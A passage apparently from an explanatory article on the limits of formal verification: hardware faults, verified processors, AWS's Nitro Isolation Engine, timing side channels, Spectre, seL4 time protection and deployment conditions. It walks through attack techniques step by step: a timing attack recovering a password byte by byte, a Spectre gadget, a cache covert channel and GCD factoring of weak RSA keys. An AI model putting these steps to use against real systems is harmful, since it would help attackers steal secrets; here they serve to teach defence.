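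This was a fairly safe kind of modelling error. The model allowed behavior that a correct chip should not have, so the proof failed and people investigated. The dangerous errors are those where the model rules out something that real chips do and the proof succeeds anyway. This could happen in at least two places in the xv6 proof. The Sail model fixes the TLB as a table of 64 entries with one possible slot for each translation, although real chips have other designs. The model of shared memory also keeps each core's writes in order, but RISC-V allows some chips to reorder them, and the theorem doesn't cover xv6 on chips that do.

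Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran tests to compare their model with QEMU and two RISC-V designs, JH7110 and CVA6. Such tests are the main defence against modelling the hardware too optimistically, but they cover only the cases someone tries. Translating the model can also introduce errors. The tool that converted the Sail model to Lean evaluated B in "A and B" even when A was false, including any side effects.

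The meaning of the theorem about xv6's console output depends on about 24,000 lines of definitions describing the machine. seL4 has its own hardware model and also leaves about 1,500 lines of assembly and boot code unproved. Relying on a long machine description to avoid trusting unproved boot code still seems worthwhile, because every project that targets RISC-V can use and test the same Sail model, while each kernel has its own boot code.

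### Wrong designs and faulty chips

Even an accurate copy of the manual can be a poor model of a particular chip. A *design error* makes every chip of a given version depart from the manual in the same way. In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium processor discovered that it divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and got 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The error occurred because a lookup table in the chip lacked some entries. A *physical fault* occurs in an individual chip whose design is sound, and is caused by a manufacturing defect, wear, radiation or an unstable power supply. Replacing a chip with another of the same version fixes a physical fault but not a design error.

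The most harmful physical faults are the ones nobody notices. In *silent data corruption*, hardware computes a wrong result and leaves no detectable trace, so the application continues with the wrong result (Meta, 2025). Large operators began describing the problem publicly in 2021. Google's engineers reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. One core made encryption errors that its own decryption exactly reversed, so a round-trip test on that core would have passed, but text encrypted there decrypted to gibberish everywhere else.

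Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a database that was missing rows. The software computed the size of each of the database's files before decompressing it. One faulty core sometimes computed the size as zero, so the software skipped the file. Among other mistakes, that core computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) has since reported better measurements, from Google's fleet. It estimates that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that the factory's tests missed, while the industry expects 100 to 500 or fewer. About 1,000 per million cause silent corruption. That rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 hardware platforms, with no clear improvement in newer generations. Mitra and colleagues call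 these figures lower bounds because their tests also miss some bad chips. The estimate of 5,000 excludes known design errors, although these are hard to distinguish from manufacturing defects. When Google returned suspicious chips to their makers, the makers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of cases.

A defective chip produces wrong outputs only occasionally. Among known bad processors on two of the platforms, the median chip produced about one wrong output every 1,200 hours of checking (820,000 per billion hours). A short test can miss a fault this rare, but it still matters on a server that runs for years.

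Testing before use catches only a minority of defective machines. On one widely deployed Google platform, it found 12% of them. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 faulty GPUs (the processors that do most AI training) from ByteDance's production clusters. Only 25% of the faults showed up before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year afterwards. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. When the researchers reran the computation that had triggered the alarm, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million tries.

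The two groups disagree somewhat about the cause. Zheng and colleagues blame gradual wear from heavy use, while Mitra and colleagues mostly blame manufacturing defects, some of which take time to develop, and do not think ordinary end-of-life ageing explains the early failures. The ByteDance sample is small and consists only of GPUs, so both may be right about their own machines. Either way, a chip that was sound when installed may develop faults later.

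Error-correcting memory doesn't solve this problem, because it protects stored data and these faults usually occur during calculation. Checks in the software help more. On the Google platform, checks built into important services found 10% of the defective machines, after all the other methods had missed them. Proofs are commonly used to justify deleting checks that the proof shows can never fail, but this calls for care in a large data centre, where a redundant check can catch a bad processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, for example, removed a test of the number of arguments from xv6 because the proof showed that the caller had already made it. That was sensible for a teaching kernel, and the test was off by one anyway.

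A proof should, however, make hardware faults easier to diagnose. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers usually blame their own code first and often waste days or weeks looking for a software bug that isn't there. If a function with a checked proof returns a wrong answer, its source code is unlikely to be the cause, so engineers can start checking the hardware and the other assumptions much sooner.

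Attackers can deliberately cause one kind of physical fault, called *Rowhammer*. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row many thousands of times in quick succession, it can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. In 2014 researchers induced such flips in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, and in 2015 Google researchers used them to take control of a Linux machine by changing its page tables. Manufacturers have added defences, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them. Rowhammer undermines a proof of isolation because the proof assumes that a memory cell keeps its value until something writes to it. A kernel can assign two programs separate pages, exactly as its specification requires, but if those pages lie in neighbouring rows, one program may be able to flip bits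 in the other's memory.

### Proving the processor as well

Proofs can at least cover design errors in the processor. Several research groups have verified a program together with the circuit design of the processor that runs it. In 2019 the developers of CakeML, a verified compiler for a functional programming language, joined its proof to one for a simple processor called Silver. The combined theorem covers compiled programs running on the circuit. In 2021 Andres Erbsen and colleagues did the same for a RISC-V processor and a program that switches a light on or off when a valid command arrives over the network. They proved that no sequence of packets, even malformed ones, could make the system violate its specification. A successor in 2024 verified a more ambitious program, a small server that accepts only cryptographically authenticated commands, but its theorem stopped at the machine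 code, so the processor's correctness remained an assumption.

*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) verifies a more realistic processor, which works on several instructions at once, predicts which way a program will branch, and handles interrupts. The paper connects the processor's proof to an analysis of a program for the Salsa20 cipher to obtain one theorem covering both correctness and confidentiality, including what an observer could learn from the processor's timing.

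In a joined proof, nobody has to trust the model of the instruction set, because the final theorem doesn't mention it. Suppose the model gave the wrong rule for `add`. If the processor's designers had built a correct adder, the proof that the processor matches the model would fail. If they had built an adder that followed the wrong rule, the program would still meet its specification on that chip, because the software proof used the same rule.

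These systems are still very small. Granite's processor supports only some RISC-V instructions and runs a single thread from instruction memory that programs cannot change. Its proof technique also does not obviously extend to chips whose parts run on different clocks, which include most large chips. The theorems go no further than the circuit design, so users still have to trust the tools that turn the design into a physical layout, the factory, the power supply, and whatever shielding or chance keeps radiation from flipping a bit. Proving the chip designs correct would not have prevented the defects in Google's fleet.

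### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs a verified component on a much larger machine. Cloud companies run many customers' virtual machines on one physical server, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. AWS announced its verified component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, in December 2025 and has since made it a permanent part of all servers with its 192-core Graviton5 processor. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the engine is part of the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud.

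AWS moved the code that enforces isolation into a small new layer beneath its hypervisor, the Nitro Isolation Engine, so that it would not have to verify the whole hypervisor. The old hypervisor still determines which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it has to go through the engine for anything that touches a customer's memory or registers, and the engine checks each request. Mulligan (2025) explains in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine controls access mainly through a second set of page tables. A virtual machine manages its own page tables, which map to addresses it treats as physical. The second set translates those addresses into real ones, so a virtual machine cannot reach a page that the engine has not mapped for it.

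The Isabelle/HOL proof grew from about 260,000 lines at the announcement to 330,000 in 2026. It shows that the verified operations follow their specification, never crash or misuse memory, and always finish. It also shows that one virtual machine cannot alter another's private state or gain information about it, except through flows the specification permits.

Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* names two assumptions, that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, and refers readers to a white paper for more detail. seL4's developers no longer have to assume a correct compiler on some architectures, because they check the binary. The hardware assumption is a big one for a new 192-core processor. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* says that the proof rests on a written specification of Graviton5's architecture, and that AWS used Isabelle to generate executable code from its specifications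 for conformance testing. Such testing is sensible, but it can't show that every chip behaves as specified. AWS also proved the engine's locks correct with two other tools, Iris and Verus, so someone presumably has to check that those results mean the same thing in the Isabelle proof.

The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan's announcement described functional correctness "for all operations", but Chong, Dockins and colleagues later gave a narrower list, which includes the main operations for managing virtual machines and only some of the code that handles failed memory accesses. Proofs of the code that manages PCI devices and virtual interrupts are still to come. PCI is the usual way to attach network cards and disk controllers, the devices that most often write to memory directly. A customer who wants to know what stops a device assigned to one virtual machine from writing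 into another's memory should therefore ask AWS whether the proof covers that code yet. Saidi writes that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, which would let them check this themselves.

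## Can a proved program still leak secrets or miss a deadline?

A program can leak a secret through its running time even if a proof covers every line and the processor follows its manual exactly. A specification usually describes a program's outputs, and two programs with identical outputs can take very different amounts of time. Environment models mostly leave out time as well. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) notes that the seL4 verification does not model time.

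### Guessing a password one byte at a time

This C function compares a guess with an 8-byte password:

```c
int check(const char *guess, const char *password) {
    for (int i = 0; i < 8; i++)
        if (guess[i] != password[i])
            return 0;               // stop at the first wrong byte
    return 1;
}
```

It returns 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise, which is all a normal specification would require. But the loop runs once if the first byte of the guess is wrong and at least twice if it is right.

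An attacker who can measure the difference tries all 256 values of the first byte and keeps the one that takes longest. The attacker then does the same for the second byte, and so on, until the check succeeds. This takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 tries. Without the timing, the attacker might have to try all 256⁸ possible passwords, about 18 billion billion. Real timings vary for unrelated reasons, so the attacker may have to repeat each guess many times, but the total is still tiny by comparison.

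A safer version always looks at all eight bytes:

```c
int check(const char *guess, const char *password) {
    unsigned char diff = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 8; i++)
        diff |= guess[i] ^ password[i];   // nonzero if the bytes differ
    return diff == 0;
}
```

A proof of functional correctness goes through equally well for both versions.

Attacks like this work on real cryptography. In 1996, Paul Kocher showed how to recover secret keys by timing the main calculation in RSA, a widely used encryption method (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, *DALC-CT*, 2026). Other researchers later recovered keys remotely from the RSA code in OpenSSL, a popular cryptographic library.

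### A property of two runs

A *side channel* is an observable effect of running a program, such as its timing, that reveals data its outputs do not. The usual defence is *constant-time code*, in which branches, memory addresses and the inputs to variable-time instructions do not depend on secret data. Branches determine which instructions run, and memory addresses affect timing because a processor reads data much faster if it is already in a cache. Variable-time instructions, such as division on many processors, take longer for some numbers than for others. Despite its name, constant-time code may still have a running time that depends on public data, such as the length of a message.

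To prove that code is constant-time, researchers add a record of these events to the model of the language or processor. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, describes the usual rules. Each branch records its condition, each memory access records its address, and in some versions each variable-time instruction records its operands or their size. Write Obs(P, p, s) for the resulting list, the *observation trace*, when program P runs on public input p and secret s. P is constant-time if

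> for every p and any two secrets s₁ and s₂: Obs(P, p, s₁) = Obs(P, p, s₂).

If the guess is "aaaaaaaa", the first version of `check` leaves its loop in round 1 for a password that starts with "b" and in round 2 for one that starts with "ab". The traces differ, so this version isn't constant-time. The second version has the same trace for every password.

The theorems discussed so far state that each run satisfies a specification. Constant time cannot be stated this way, because no single run of the password check does anything wrong. The leak appears only when two runs are compared. A proof that an implementation meets a looser specification can therefore miss a leak. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a random-number function whose specification allows it to return any integer. A version that returned a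 secret variable's value would meet that specification.

The definition also depends on listing the right events. The verified library HACL* assumes that integer multiplication always takes the same time. Lau and colleagues point out that this is false on some Arm and 32-bit Intel platforms.

### How compilers put the branches back

Most cryptographic libraries contain C code that their developers wrote to be constant-time, and users compile it with ordinary compilers. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested whether such code is still constant-time after compilation. They compiled eight well-known libraries, including HACL*, OpenSSL and Google's BoringSSL, for six processor architectures, using many versions of GCC and LLVM and up to seven optimisation levels. They counted each cryptographic algorithm in each binary as a separate experiment. Of the 44,604 experiments,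 37,818 finished, and the others failed to compile or ran out of memory.

They ran each algorithm eight times in an emulator, with different secret keys and all other randomness fixed, and recorded the path through the code and the memory addresses accessed. Any difference between the traces had to come from the key. They then filtered out leaks that were already in the source code, leaving only those the compiler had introduced.

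Of the 5,716 binaries that compiled, 429 (7.5%) had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 368 (6.4%) had at least one memory access that did. The problems were in five libraries: BearSSL, BoringSSL, Botan, Libsodium and HACL*. HACL* had these problems even though its developers had formally verified that the source code had no such leaks.

The HACL* code had to choose between two numbers, x and y, according to a secret bit. Simplified, it did this without a branch:

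```c
mask   = create_bitmask(bit);          // all ones if bit is 1, else all zeros
result = (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
```

If the bit is 1, the first half of the expression gives x and the second gives 0, so the result is x. If the bit is 0, the result is y. The processor executes the same instructions either way. For RISC-V and 32-bit Intel processors, some versions of LLVM compiled this into the equivalent of

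```c
if (bit) result = x; else result = y;
```

One of LLVM's optimisation passes recognises the mask pattern and replaces it with an abstract "select" operation. A later stage picks instructions for each processor. On 64-bit Intel processors it sometimes picks a conditional move, which needs no branch, but on RISC-V it may pick a branch. On 32-bit Arm, the binary leaked the bit through a memory address instead. It calculated the address of the chosen number and loaded the number from there, so the secret determined which address was read.

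Both versions give the same result for every input, so the change is not a miscompilation, and even a compiler with a complete proof of ordinary correctness could make it.

Schneider and colleagues found more affected binaries for the less common architectures, but they also found some for 64-bit Intel and Arm processors. On both, LLVM compiled BearSSL's modular exponentiation, a calculation that RSA depends on, so that a secret determined a memory address. Switching optimisation off does not reliably prevent these problems, since GCC added a secret-dependent branch to Botan's 128-bit addition even at its lowest optimisation setting.

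The study detects secret dependence, which an attacker may not be able to exploit. Some secret-dependent operations might reveal a whole key, and others only one bit or nothing useful. The percentages also don't estimate how many installed libraries leak, because a rare combination of compiler and processor counts as much as a common one. The study could also easily have missed leaks, because eight runs may never reach an unusual case and the tool ignored variable-time instructions. It found no secret dependence in three libraries, but it excluded routines that use *blinding*, which hides timing differences by randomising the calculation.

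HACL*'s developers had advised users to compile it with a verified compiler such as CompCert. Schneider and colleagues acknowledged this when they reported the problem, but added that many people use ordinary compilers anyway.

### Compilers that preserve the property

CompCert's original theorem doesn't cover timing. Barthe reports that researchers have since produced machine-checked proofs that constant time is preserved by both a slightly modified CompCert and Jasmin, a verified compiler for a language of the same name. He says it is perhaps surprising that existing verified compilers already mostly preserved this property.

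Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, proved a similar result for the compiler of Bedrock2, a small C-like language. Their starting point is to require a function f that calculates the binary's trace from the source program's trace. Roughly,

> Obs(binary, p, s) = f(p, Obs(source, p, s)).

The secret s affects the right-hand side only through the source trace. If two secrets give the same source trace, f gives the same result for both, so the binary's traces are also equal. LLVM's compilation of HACL* doesn't meet this condition, because the secret bit appears in the binary's trace but not in the source trace.

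This requirement is too weak when the source language leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the address of newly allocated memory. Conoly and colleagues therefore also define and prove stronger versions.

A compiler can also remove leaks that the programmer left in. Ganz, Knothe and colleagues (2026) modified CompCert to rewrite branches that depend on data the programmer has marked as secret. The new code runs both sides of the branch and keeps the result it needs. They tried this on an electronic door opener with a RISC-V processor, whose decryption routine skipped a calculation whenever a secret-dependent number was zero. It skipped the calculation in about one call in 256, and the routine made 144 such calls per block.

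After the rewrite, the standard deviation of the decryption time fell from 78.8 to 19.3 processor cycles, but some statistical tests still suggested a leak. The program looked up values in tables, so the cache could still affect its timing, and the processor's multiplier finished early for some numbers. Ganz and colleagues removed the remaining cache effects by making every lookup read from all parts of the table. Proofs cover part of the rewriting step and show that it preserves the program's results, but they do not cover the program's timing.

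The main problem with these compilers is that hardly anyone uses them. They produce slower code, and Schneider and colleagues point out that they also support fewer processors than GCC and LLVM.

### Checking the finished binary

Developers who want to keep an ordinary compiler can check its output instead, much as the seL4 team does for functional correctness. A proved checker can be quite simple. Lau and colleagues took about two days to write one for RISC-V binaries and prove it sound. It steps through the program and labels each value secret or public, keeping the actual number for public values. It rejects the program if a secret reaches a branch, an address or a variable-time instruction. The checker took under a second to approve a Salsa20 cipher binary produced by a standard compiler. It is deliberately crude and doesn't support interrupt handlers, but many cryptographic routines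 are short and don't need them.

Tools that only run a program on sample inputs give weaker evidence. Njungle and colleagues built DALC-CT, which runs a function with different secrets and counts the instructions it executes in each of thirteen categories. Unequal counts reveal a violation, but a function can still have one when the counts are equal, because code that looks up entry number s in a table, where s is the secret, executes the same instructions for every s. Schneider and colleagues found this kind of secret-dependent memory access in hundreds of binaries.

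### Instructions that never officially ran

The checks described so far reason about a processor that finishes one instruction before starting the next. Fast processors don't work this way. When a branch depends on a value that hasn't yet arrived from memory, the processor guesses which way the branch will go and starts on the instructions there. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results and goes back. This is *speculative execution*. It doesn't change what the program computes, but the discarded instructions may already have changed the contents of a cache. The Spectre attacks, which researchers published in January 2018, exploit this. Here is a simple target:

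```c
if (i < length) {
    x = table[i];
    y = other[x * 64];
}
```

Suppose `table` has 16 entries and a secret byte with the value 83 lies 100 places from its start. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker runs the code many times with small values of `i`, so that the processor learns to predict that the test will succeed.
2. The attacker then sets `i` to 100. While the processor waits for `length`, it guesses that the test succeeds and reads the secret byte.
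3. It goes on to load entry 83 × 64 = 5,312 of `other`, which brings that entry into the cache.
4. `length` arrives, the test fails, and the processor discards `x` and `y`. The cache keeps the entry.
5. The attacker times reads from `other`, finds that entry 5,312 is unusually fast, and divides by 64.

In a model without speculation, the program reads neither array when `i` is 100. Its trace is the same for every value of the secret byte, so a proof that the code is constant-time can be valid. Proving this for the assembly code instead of the source doesn't help, because the model omits both loads in either case.

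### Leakage contracts

A processor's manual describes what each instruction computes and deliberately leaves designers free to make it faster. A *leakage contract* adds a list of the events that may affect timing, and requires that nothing else does. The contract that Lau and colleagues used for Granite, published in July 2026, has roughly this form:

If a program's observation trace is the same for any two secrets, then the processor's timing is also the same, cycle by cycle.

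Granite proves that its small RISC-V processor satisfies the contract. The proof compares the processor with an imaginary copy that holds dummy data in place of the secrets and receives only the events that the contract lists, such as which way each branch went. If their timing always matches, the secrets can affect timing only through those events. The processor predicts branches and fetches instructions ahead of time, but a load's address can affect timing only once the processor is certain to complete the load. In the Spectre example, neither load would start.

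The proof also exposed an omission in the contract. RISC-V programs can set the address that the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives. If a program derived this address from a secret, the code that ran next would reveal something about the secret. The first version of the contract did not list writes to that setting, and an earlier proof about constant-time software on RISC-V had also omitted them. Lau and colleagues could not complete their proof until they added these writes to the contract.

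The end-to-end theorem for the Salsa20 program, which combines this proof with the binary checker, assumes that memory response time depends on the addresses and not on the stored data, because the researchers did not verify a cache. The theorem also leaves out power consumption, which an attacker with physical access can measure. Nothing comparable exists for the processors in ordinary computers. Researchers have proposed many hardware defences against Spectre, but according to Lau and colleagues, none has a verified circuit design.

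### Time protection in seL4

Constant-time code helps a program that is trying to keep a secret. It is no use when the program that holds the secret wants to leak it, as a malicious plug-in might. Buckley and colleagues describe how such a program (the Trojan) can signal to an accomplice (the spy) through a cache, even if the kernel gives them completely separate memory:

1. The spy reads a large block of its own data, which fills the cache.
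2. The Trojan runs. To send a 1 it reads a lot of its own data, which pushes the spy's data out of the cache. To send a 0 it does nothing.
3. The spy reads its block again and times it. Slow reads mean 1, and fast reads mean 0.

seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover this signal. Ge (2018), in *Time Protection*, argued that operating systems should prevent such leaks as a matter of course, just as they prevent programs from reading each other's memory, and built a version of seL4 that does. It gives each group of programs its own share of the large caches outside the processor core. The small caches and branch predictors inside the core can't be divided in this way, so the kernel clears them whenever it switches between groups. Clearing takes longer when there is more to write back to memory, which could itself be a signal, so the kernel then waits until a fixed time has passed.

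Each group also gets its own copy of the kernel. Buckley and colleagues found that without separate copies, a Trojan could send a spy about 9.6 thousandths of a bit at a time by either making a certain system call or doing nothing. With separate copies, the figure was 0.1 thousandths, which is what random sampling error alone would produce.

Closing some leaks requires hardware support. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the x86 and Arm processors Ge tested could not clear some of the state inside the core, so some leaks were impossible to close. An open-source RISC-V processor now has an instruction, `fence.t`, that clears all of this state and waits for a set time. It adds 0.4% to the chip's circuitry. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) adapted the idea to a faster commercial RISC-V design, where software has to do part of the work.

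The proof is much less advanced. Nobody can predict the order in which a modern processor will access memory, so Buckley and colleagues work with the set of all addresses that a group of programs might access. They proved that if this set always stays within the group's own share, and the hardware clears and waits as it should, then the system has time protection, whatever the order of accesses. They had not yet proved that seL4 meets the first condition.

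Even this partial work showed that one of the earlier defences was unsound. Ge's kernel read certain shared data into the cache on every switch so a spy couldn't tell whether the kernel had used it before. Buckley and colleagues realised that ordinary reads can't reliably put a cache into a known state unless someone knows exactly how the cache chooses what to discard, which manufacturers rarely publish.

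Proving the remaining condition has been slow. Many existing seL4 proofs assume that reading memory changes nothing, which was no longer true once reads added addresses to the set. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) counted more than 685 proofs still broken after the team had repaired others. The team has since switched to a set that is fixed in advance. The proof for seL4's abstract specification is still in progress, and the proof for its C code depends on it. Both proofs concern groups of programs that never communicate. A system that needs protection from this kind of leak can run a tested version of seL4 on suitable hardware, but no proved version exists yet.

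### Will it finish in time?

Deadlines are a separate problem. A controller that must close a valve within 10 milliseconds fails if it takes 20 to compute the right answer. Some proofs, such as the one for AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine, show that a program always finishes, but don't establish how long it can take. Constant-time code can also miss a deadline, since it can be equally slow for every secret.

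*Worst-case execution time* analysis calculates an upper limit that no run can exceed. An analysis tool splits the binary into blocks of instructions that always run together and works out which block can follow which. It then estimates the longest time tᵢ that each block i can take, and finds the counts nᵢ that give the largest possible value of

> t₁·n₁ + t₂·n₂ + … + t_k·n_k,

where nᵢ is the number of times block i runs. The counts have to fit together. For example, the program must enter each block as often as it leaves it, and no loop may exceed its maximum number of rounds. Somebody usually has to supply that maximum, because the tool often can't work it out from the binary. It also helps to exclude impossible paths. If two branches test the same unchanged condition, no run can take the "yes" side of one and the "no" side of the other, and a tool that doesn't know this may report a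 limit that is far too high.

Researchers once did this unusually thoroughly for seL4. *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the kernel's research group at UNSW Sydney, describes a sound analysis of the entire kernel. The group believes it was the first such analysis for any real-time operating system that protects programs from one another. The researchers proved loop limits and impossible paths on the C source code, then carried these facts over to the binary with the tool that matches it to the source.

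That analysis no longer applies. It was done for older 32-bit Arm processors, and Arm no longer publishes how long each instruction takes on newer ones. The kernel has since gained a more complicated scheduler, and the analysis tool is no longer maintained. The group is now redoing the work for RISC-V with a different tool, Heptane, which can process the whole kernel. The times it produces are not yet meaningful because the instruction times, cache delays and loop limits are placeholders. The group and a partner company are extracting real instruction times from the circuit design of an open-source processor, which would be impossible with most commercial chips.

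Modern processors are fast on average because they keep data in caches and predict what the program will do next, but both techniques also make the worst case harder to calculate, as unpublished instruction times do. Suppose a loop runs 64 times, and each round takes 10 cycles plus one read from memory. If the read takes 3 cycles when the data is in the cache and 100 when it isn't, the loop takes between 832 and 7,040 cycles. The analysis has to assume 100 cycles for every read it can't prove to be fast. On chips with several cores, the delay may also depend on how other programs are using the shared memory.

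Ganz and colleagues' door opener shows the effect in a real program. They estimated the best and worst times for the rewritten decryption routine under several simplified models of the processor. Without a cache, both were 475,200 cycles. Adding a data cache to the model widened the range to 452,000 to 556,100 cycles. Although caches are meant to make programs faster, this one raised the guaranteed upper limit by 17%.

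Barthe mentions a worst-case timing analysis that researchers formalised on top of CompCert. Such proofs can rule out mistakes in the analysis, but they still assume that the instruction times are right for the hardware. Timing many runs of a program and adding a safety margin avoids the need for published instruction times, but the slowest measured run may not be the slowest possible.

seL4's time protection needs a worst-case figure too. If the kernel's fixed wait is shorter than the longest possible switch between groups, the length of the switch can still carry a signal. Somebody therefore has to choose a wait that is long enough and set it correctly on each machine. System designers can also shorten the worst case for deadlines by limiting what programs may ask of the kernel. Destroying kernel objects generally takes longest, so a system that gives no program the right to do this after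 start-up can work with a lower limit.

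## Who checks the configuration and the conditions of use?

seL4's developers can't check whether a product withholds the right to destroy kernel objects, because the product's designers hand out the rights themselves. Many of a proof's assumptions are like this. They concern how other people build, start and call the program, sometimes years after its authors finished the proof.

### A caller that ignores the bound

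This function, in the style of Verus, converts milliseconds to microseconds:

```rust
fn to_microseconds(ms: u32) -> (us: u32)
    requires ms <= 4_294_967
    ensures us == ms * 1000
{ ms * 1000 }
```

A `u32` holds whole numbers up to 4,294,967,295, so 4,294,967 is the largest input whose result fits. With that bound the proof is trivial.

Verus enforces the bound only on verified callers. Unverified Rust code can also call the function, and the compiled program omits the `requires` line. Suppose such code reads a session timeout from a settings file and passes it to this function. A timeout of 60 minutes, or 3,600,000 milliseconds, works. If an administrator raises it to 75 minutes, or 4,500,000 milliseconds, the result in an ordinary optimised build wraps around to 205,032,704 microseconds, and the program logs users out after 3 minutes and 25 seconds. The code has not changed, and the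 function would still pass verification.

The best repair here is to return a 64-bit number, which can hold every possible result and so needs no bound. Some preconditions are harder to remove. Binary search works only if the list is sorted, as Computer Things points out, and checking this on every call would mean reading the whole list, which binary search is meant to avoid.

An operating-system kernel can't rely on its callers, since some may be malicious. seL4 therefore checks the arguments of each system call at run time, and its correctness proof covers any call a program makes. A library that expects unverified callers would benefit from doing the same where the checks add little overhead.

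### The conditions on 239 proofs

Real proofs often depend on many more conditions than a single bound. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced in October that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project for open-source software, feeds generated inputs into a library. Each theorem states that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. The program must be a single-threaded RISC-V binary with its libraries built in, running on Linux as modeled in the proof, with a fixed amount of memory.

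Few users will meet all of these conditions. A web server that calls one of the libraries from several threads on an Intel processor runs a different binary in a different way, and it may call functions that the fuzz tests never reach. The server should still benefit once its owner installs the patched version, because Claude patched the bugs it found and a bug in a library's source code usually affects every platform.

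A program's memory limit is easy to overlook. Data centres often run programs in containers, which limit how much memory each may use, and the operating system may kill a program that exceeds its limit. A full disk can also stop a program that must save data before it continues. Proofs about such limits seem to be rare. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 systems, and its table of proved properties mentions memory constraints for only one, SHOLIS, which advises ships' crews on when a helicopter can safely take off or land.

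### Keys that were not random

Proofs about cryptographic code usually assume that the keys are secret and random, which depends on the machine that generates them. An RSA public key contains a number N = p·q, where p and q are large secret primes. Anyone who learns p or q can work out the private key. Factoring N directly is impractical for a large key, but suppose two devices happen to choose the same p:

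> N₁ = p·q₁ and N₂ = p·q₂, so the greatest common divisor of N₁ and N₂ is p.

Computers can find greatest common divisors very quickly, even for huge numbers. For example, two keys made from tiny primes might be 143 and 187. Their greatest common divisor is 11, so they factor as 11 × 13 and 11 × 17.

In 2012 Nadia Heninger and colleagues collected public keys from across the internet and used this method to recover the private keys of about 0.5% of the hosts they found using TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Most were routers and similar devices that had created their keys soon after first starting up, before gathering enough unpredictable data. A correctness proof of the key-generation code would not have prevented this, because the code's arithmetic was correct.

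### Which seL4 is the verified one?

Build settings can also take a product outside a proof. seL4's source code contains many optional parts, and the settings determine which of them end up in the kernel. The proof covers the C code that remains after this selection, so a different setting can produce a kernel that nobody has verified. The seL4 project publishes nine configurations with finished or unfinished proofs. In the table, integrity means that programs can't change data without permission, and confidentiality means that they can't learn it without permission.

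| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabre Lite, 32-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Sabre Lite with real-time extensions | In progress | Not listed | Not listed |
| i.MX 8M Mini, 32-bit Arm | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |
| Tegra TK1, 32-bit Arm, as hypervisor | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |
| Odroid XU4, 32-bit Arm, as hypervisor | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |
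| Jetson TX2, 64-bit Arm, as hypervisor | Proved | In progress | Not listed |
| HiFive, 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| HiFive with real-time extensions | In progress | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Intel | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |

seL4's proof of confidentiality does not cover Intel boards, but a manufacturer could easily ship the kernel on one and describe it as having that proof. The proof does cover the Sabre Lite board, but only with floating-point support switched off, so a developer who turns it on is no longer using the verified configuration. None of the nine verified configurations covers the debugging and profiling interfaces.

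In July 2024, seL4's developers fixed a bug in Arm builds that combined hypervisor support with support for several processor cores. According to seL4's changelog, nobody had verified or thoroughly tested this combination, but people generally assumed that it worked. In versions 12.0.0 and 12.1.0, any program able to create a virtual processor could crash the whole machine by requesting an interrupt for a virtual processor that did not belong to any thread, which made the kernel follow a null pointer. The proof rules out this type of bug in the verified configurations, and the changelog lists none of them as affected.

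The verified set is growing slowly. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) lists 29 platforms that seL4 runs on, and the changelog records the addition of the Raspberry Pi 4 and one other platform to the verified 64-bit Arm configurations. Users can check their own builds. seL4's build system comes with a settings file for each verified configuration and saves the selected C text as `kernel_all_pp.c`. A user can build the verified configuration from the same version of seL4 and compare its `kernel_all_pp.c` with the product's. If the two files are identical, the C proof covers both.

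### Isolation depends on who holds which rights

Andronick, one of the researchers behind the seL4 proofs, warns in the talk *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a system built on a verified kernel configuration does not necessarily isolate its parts. Isolation also depends on the system's design and on how it starts up.

seL4 controls access with *capabilities*, tokens that a program can't forge. Each one refers to an object, such as a page of memory, and lists what its holder may do with it. When the kernel starts, it gives the first program control over nearly all the remaining memory. That program creates the others and hands out their capabilities.

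Suppose a device has a network driver and a separate program that stores encryption keys. If the first program the kernel starts gives the driver a capability to write to the key store's memory, an attacker who takes over the driver can replace the keys. The kernel will allow this, as its specification requires. The integrity theorem remains true, since it is only a proof that programs can't exceed their rights. A designer also has to consider rights that a program could acquire later, because seL4 lets programs pass capabilities to each other over channels that permit it.

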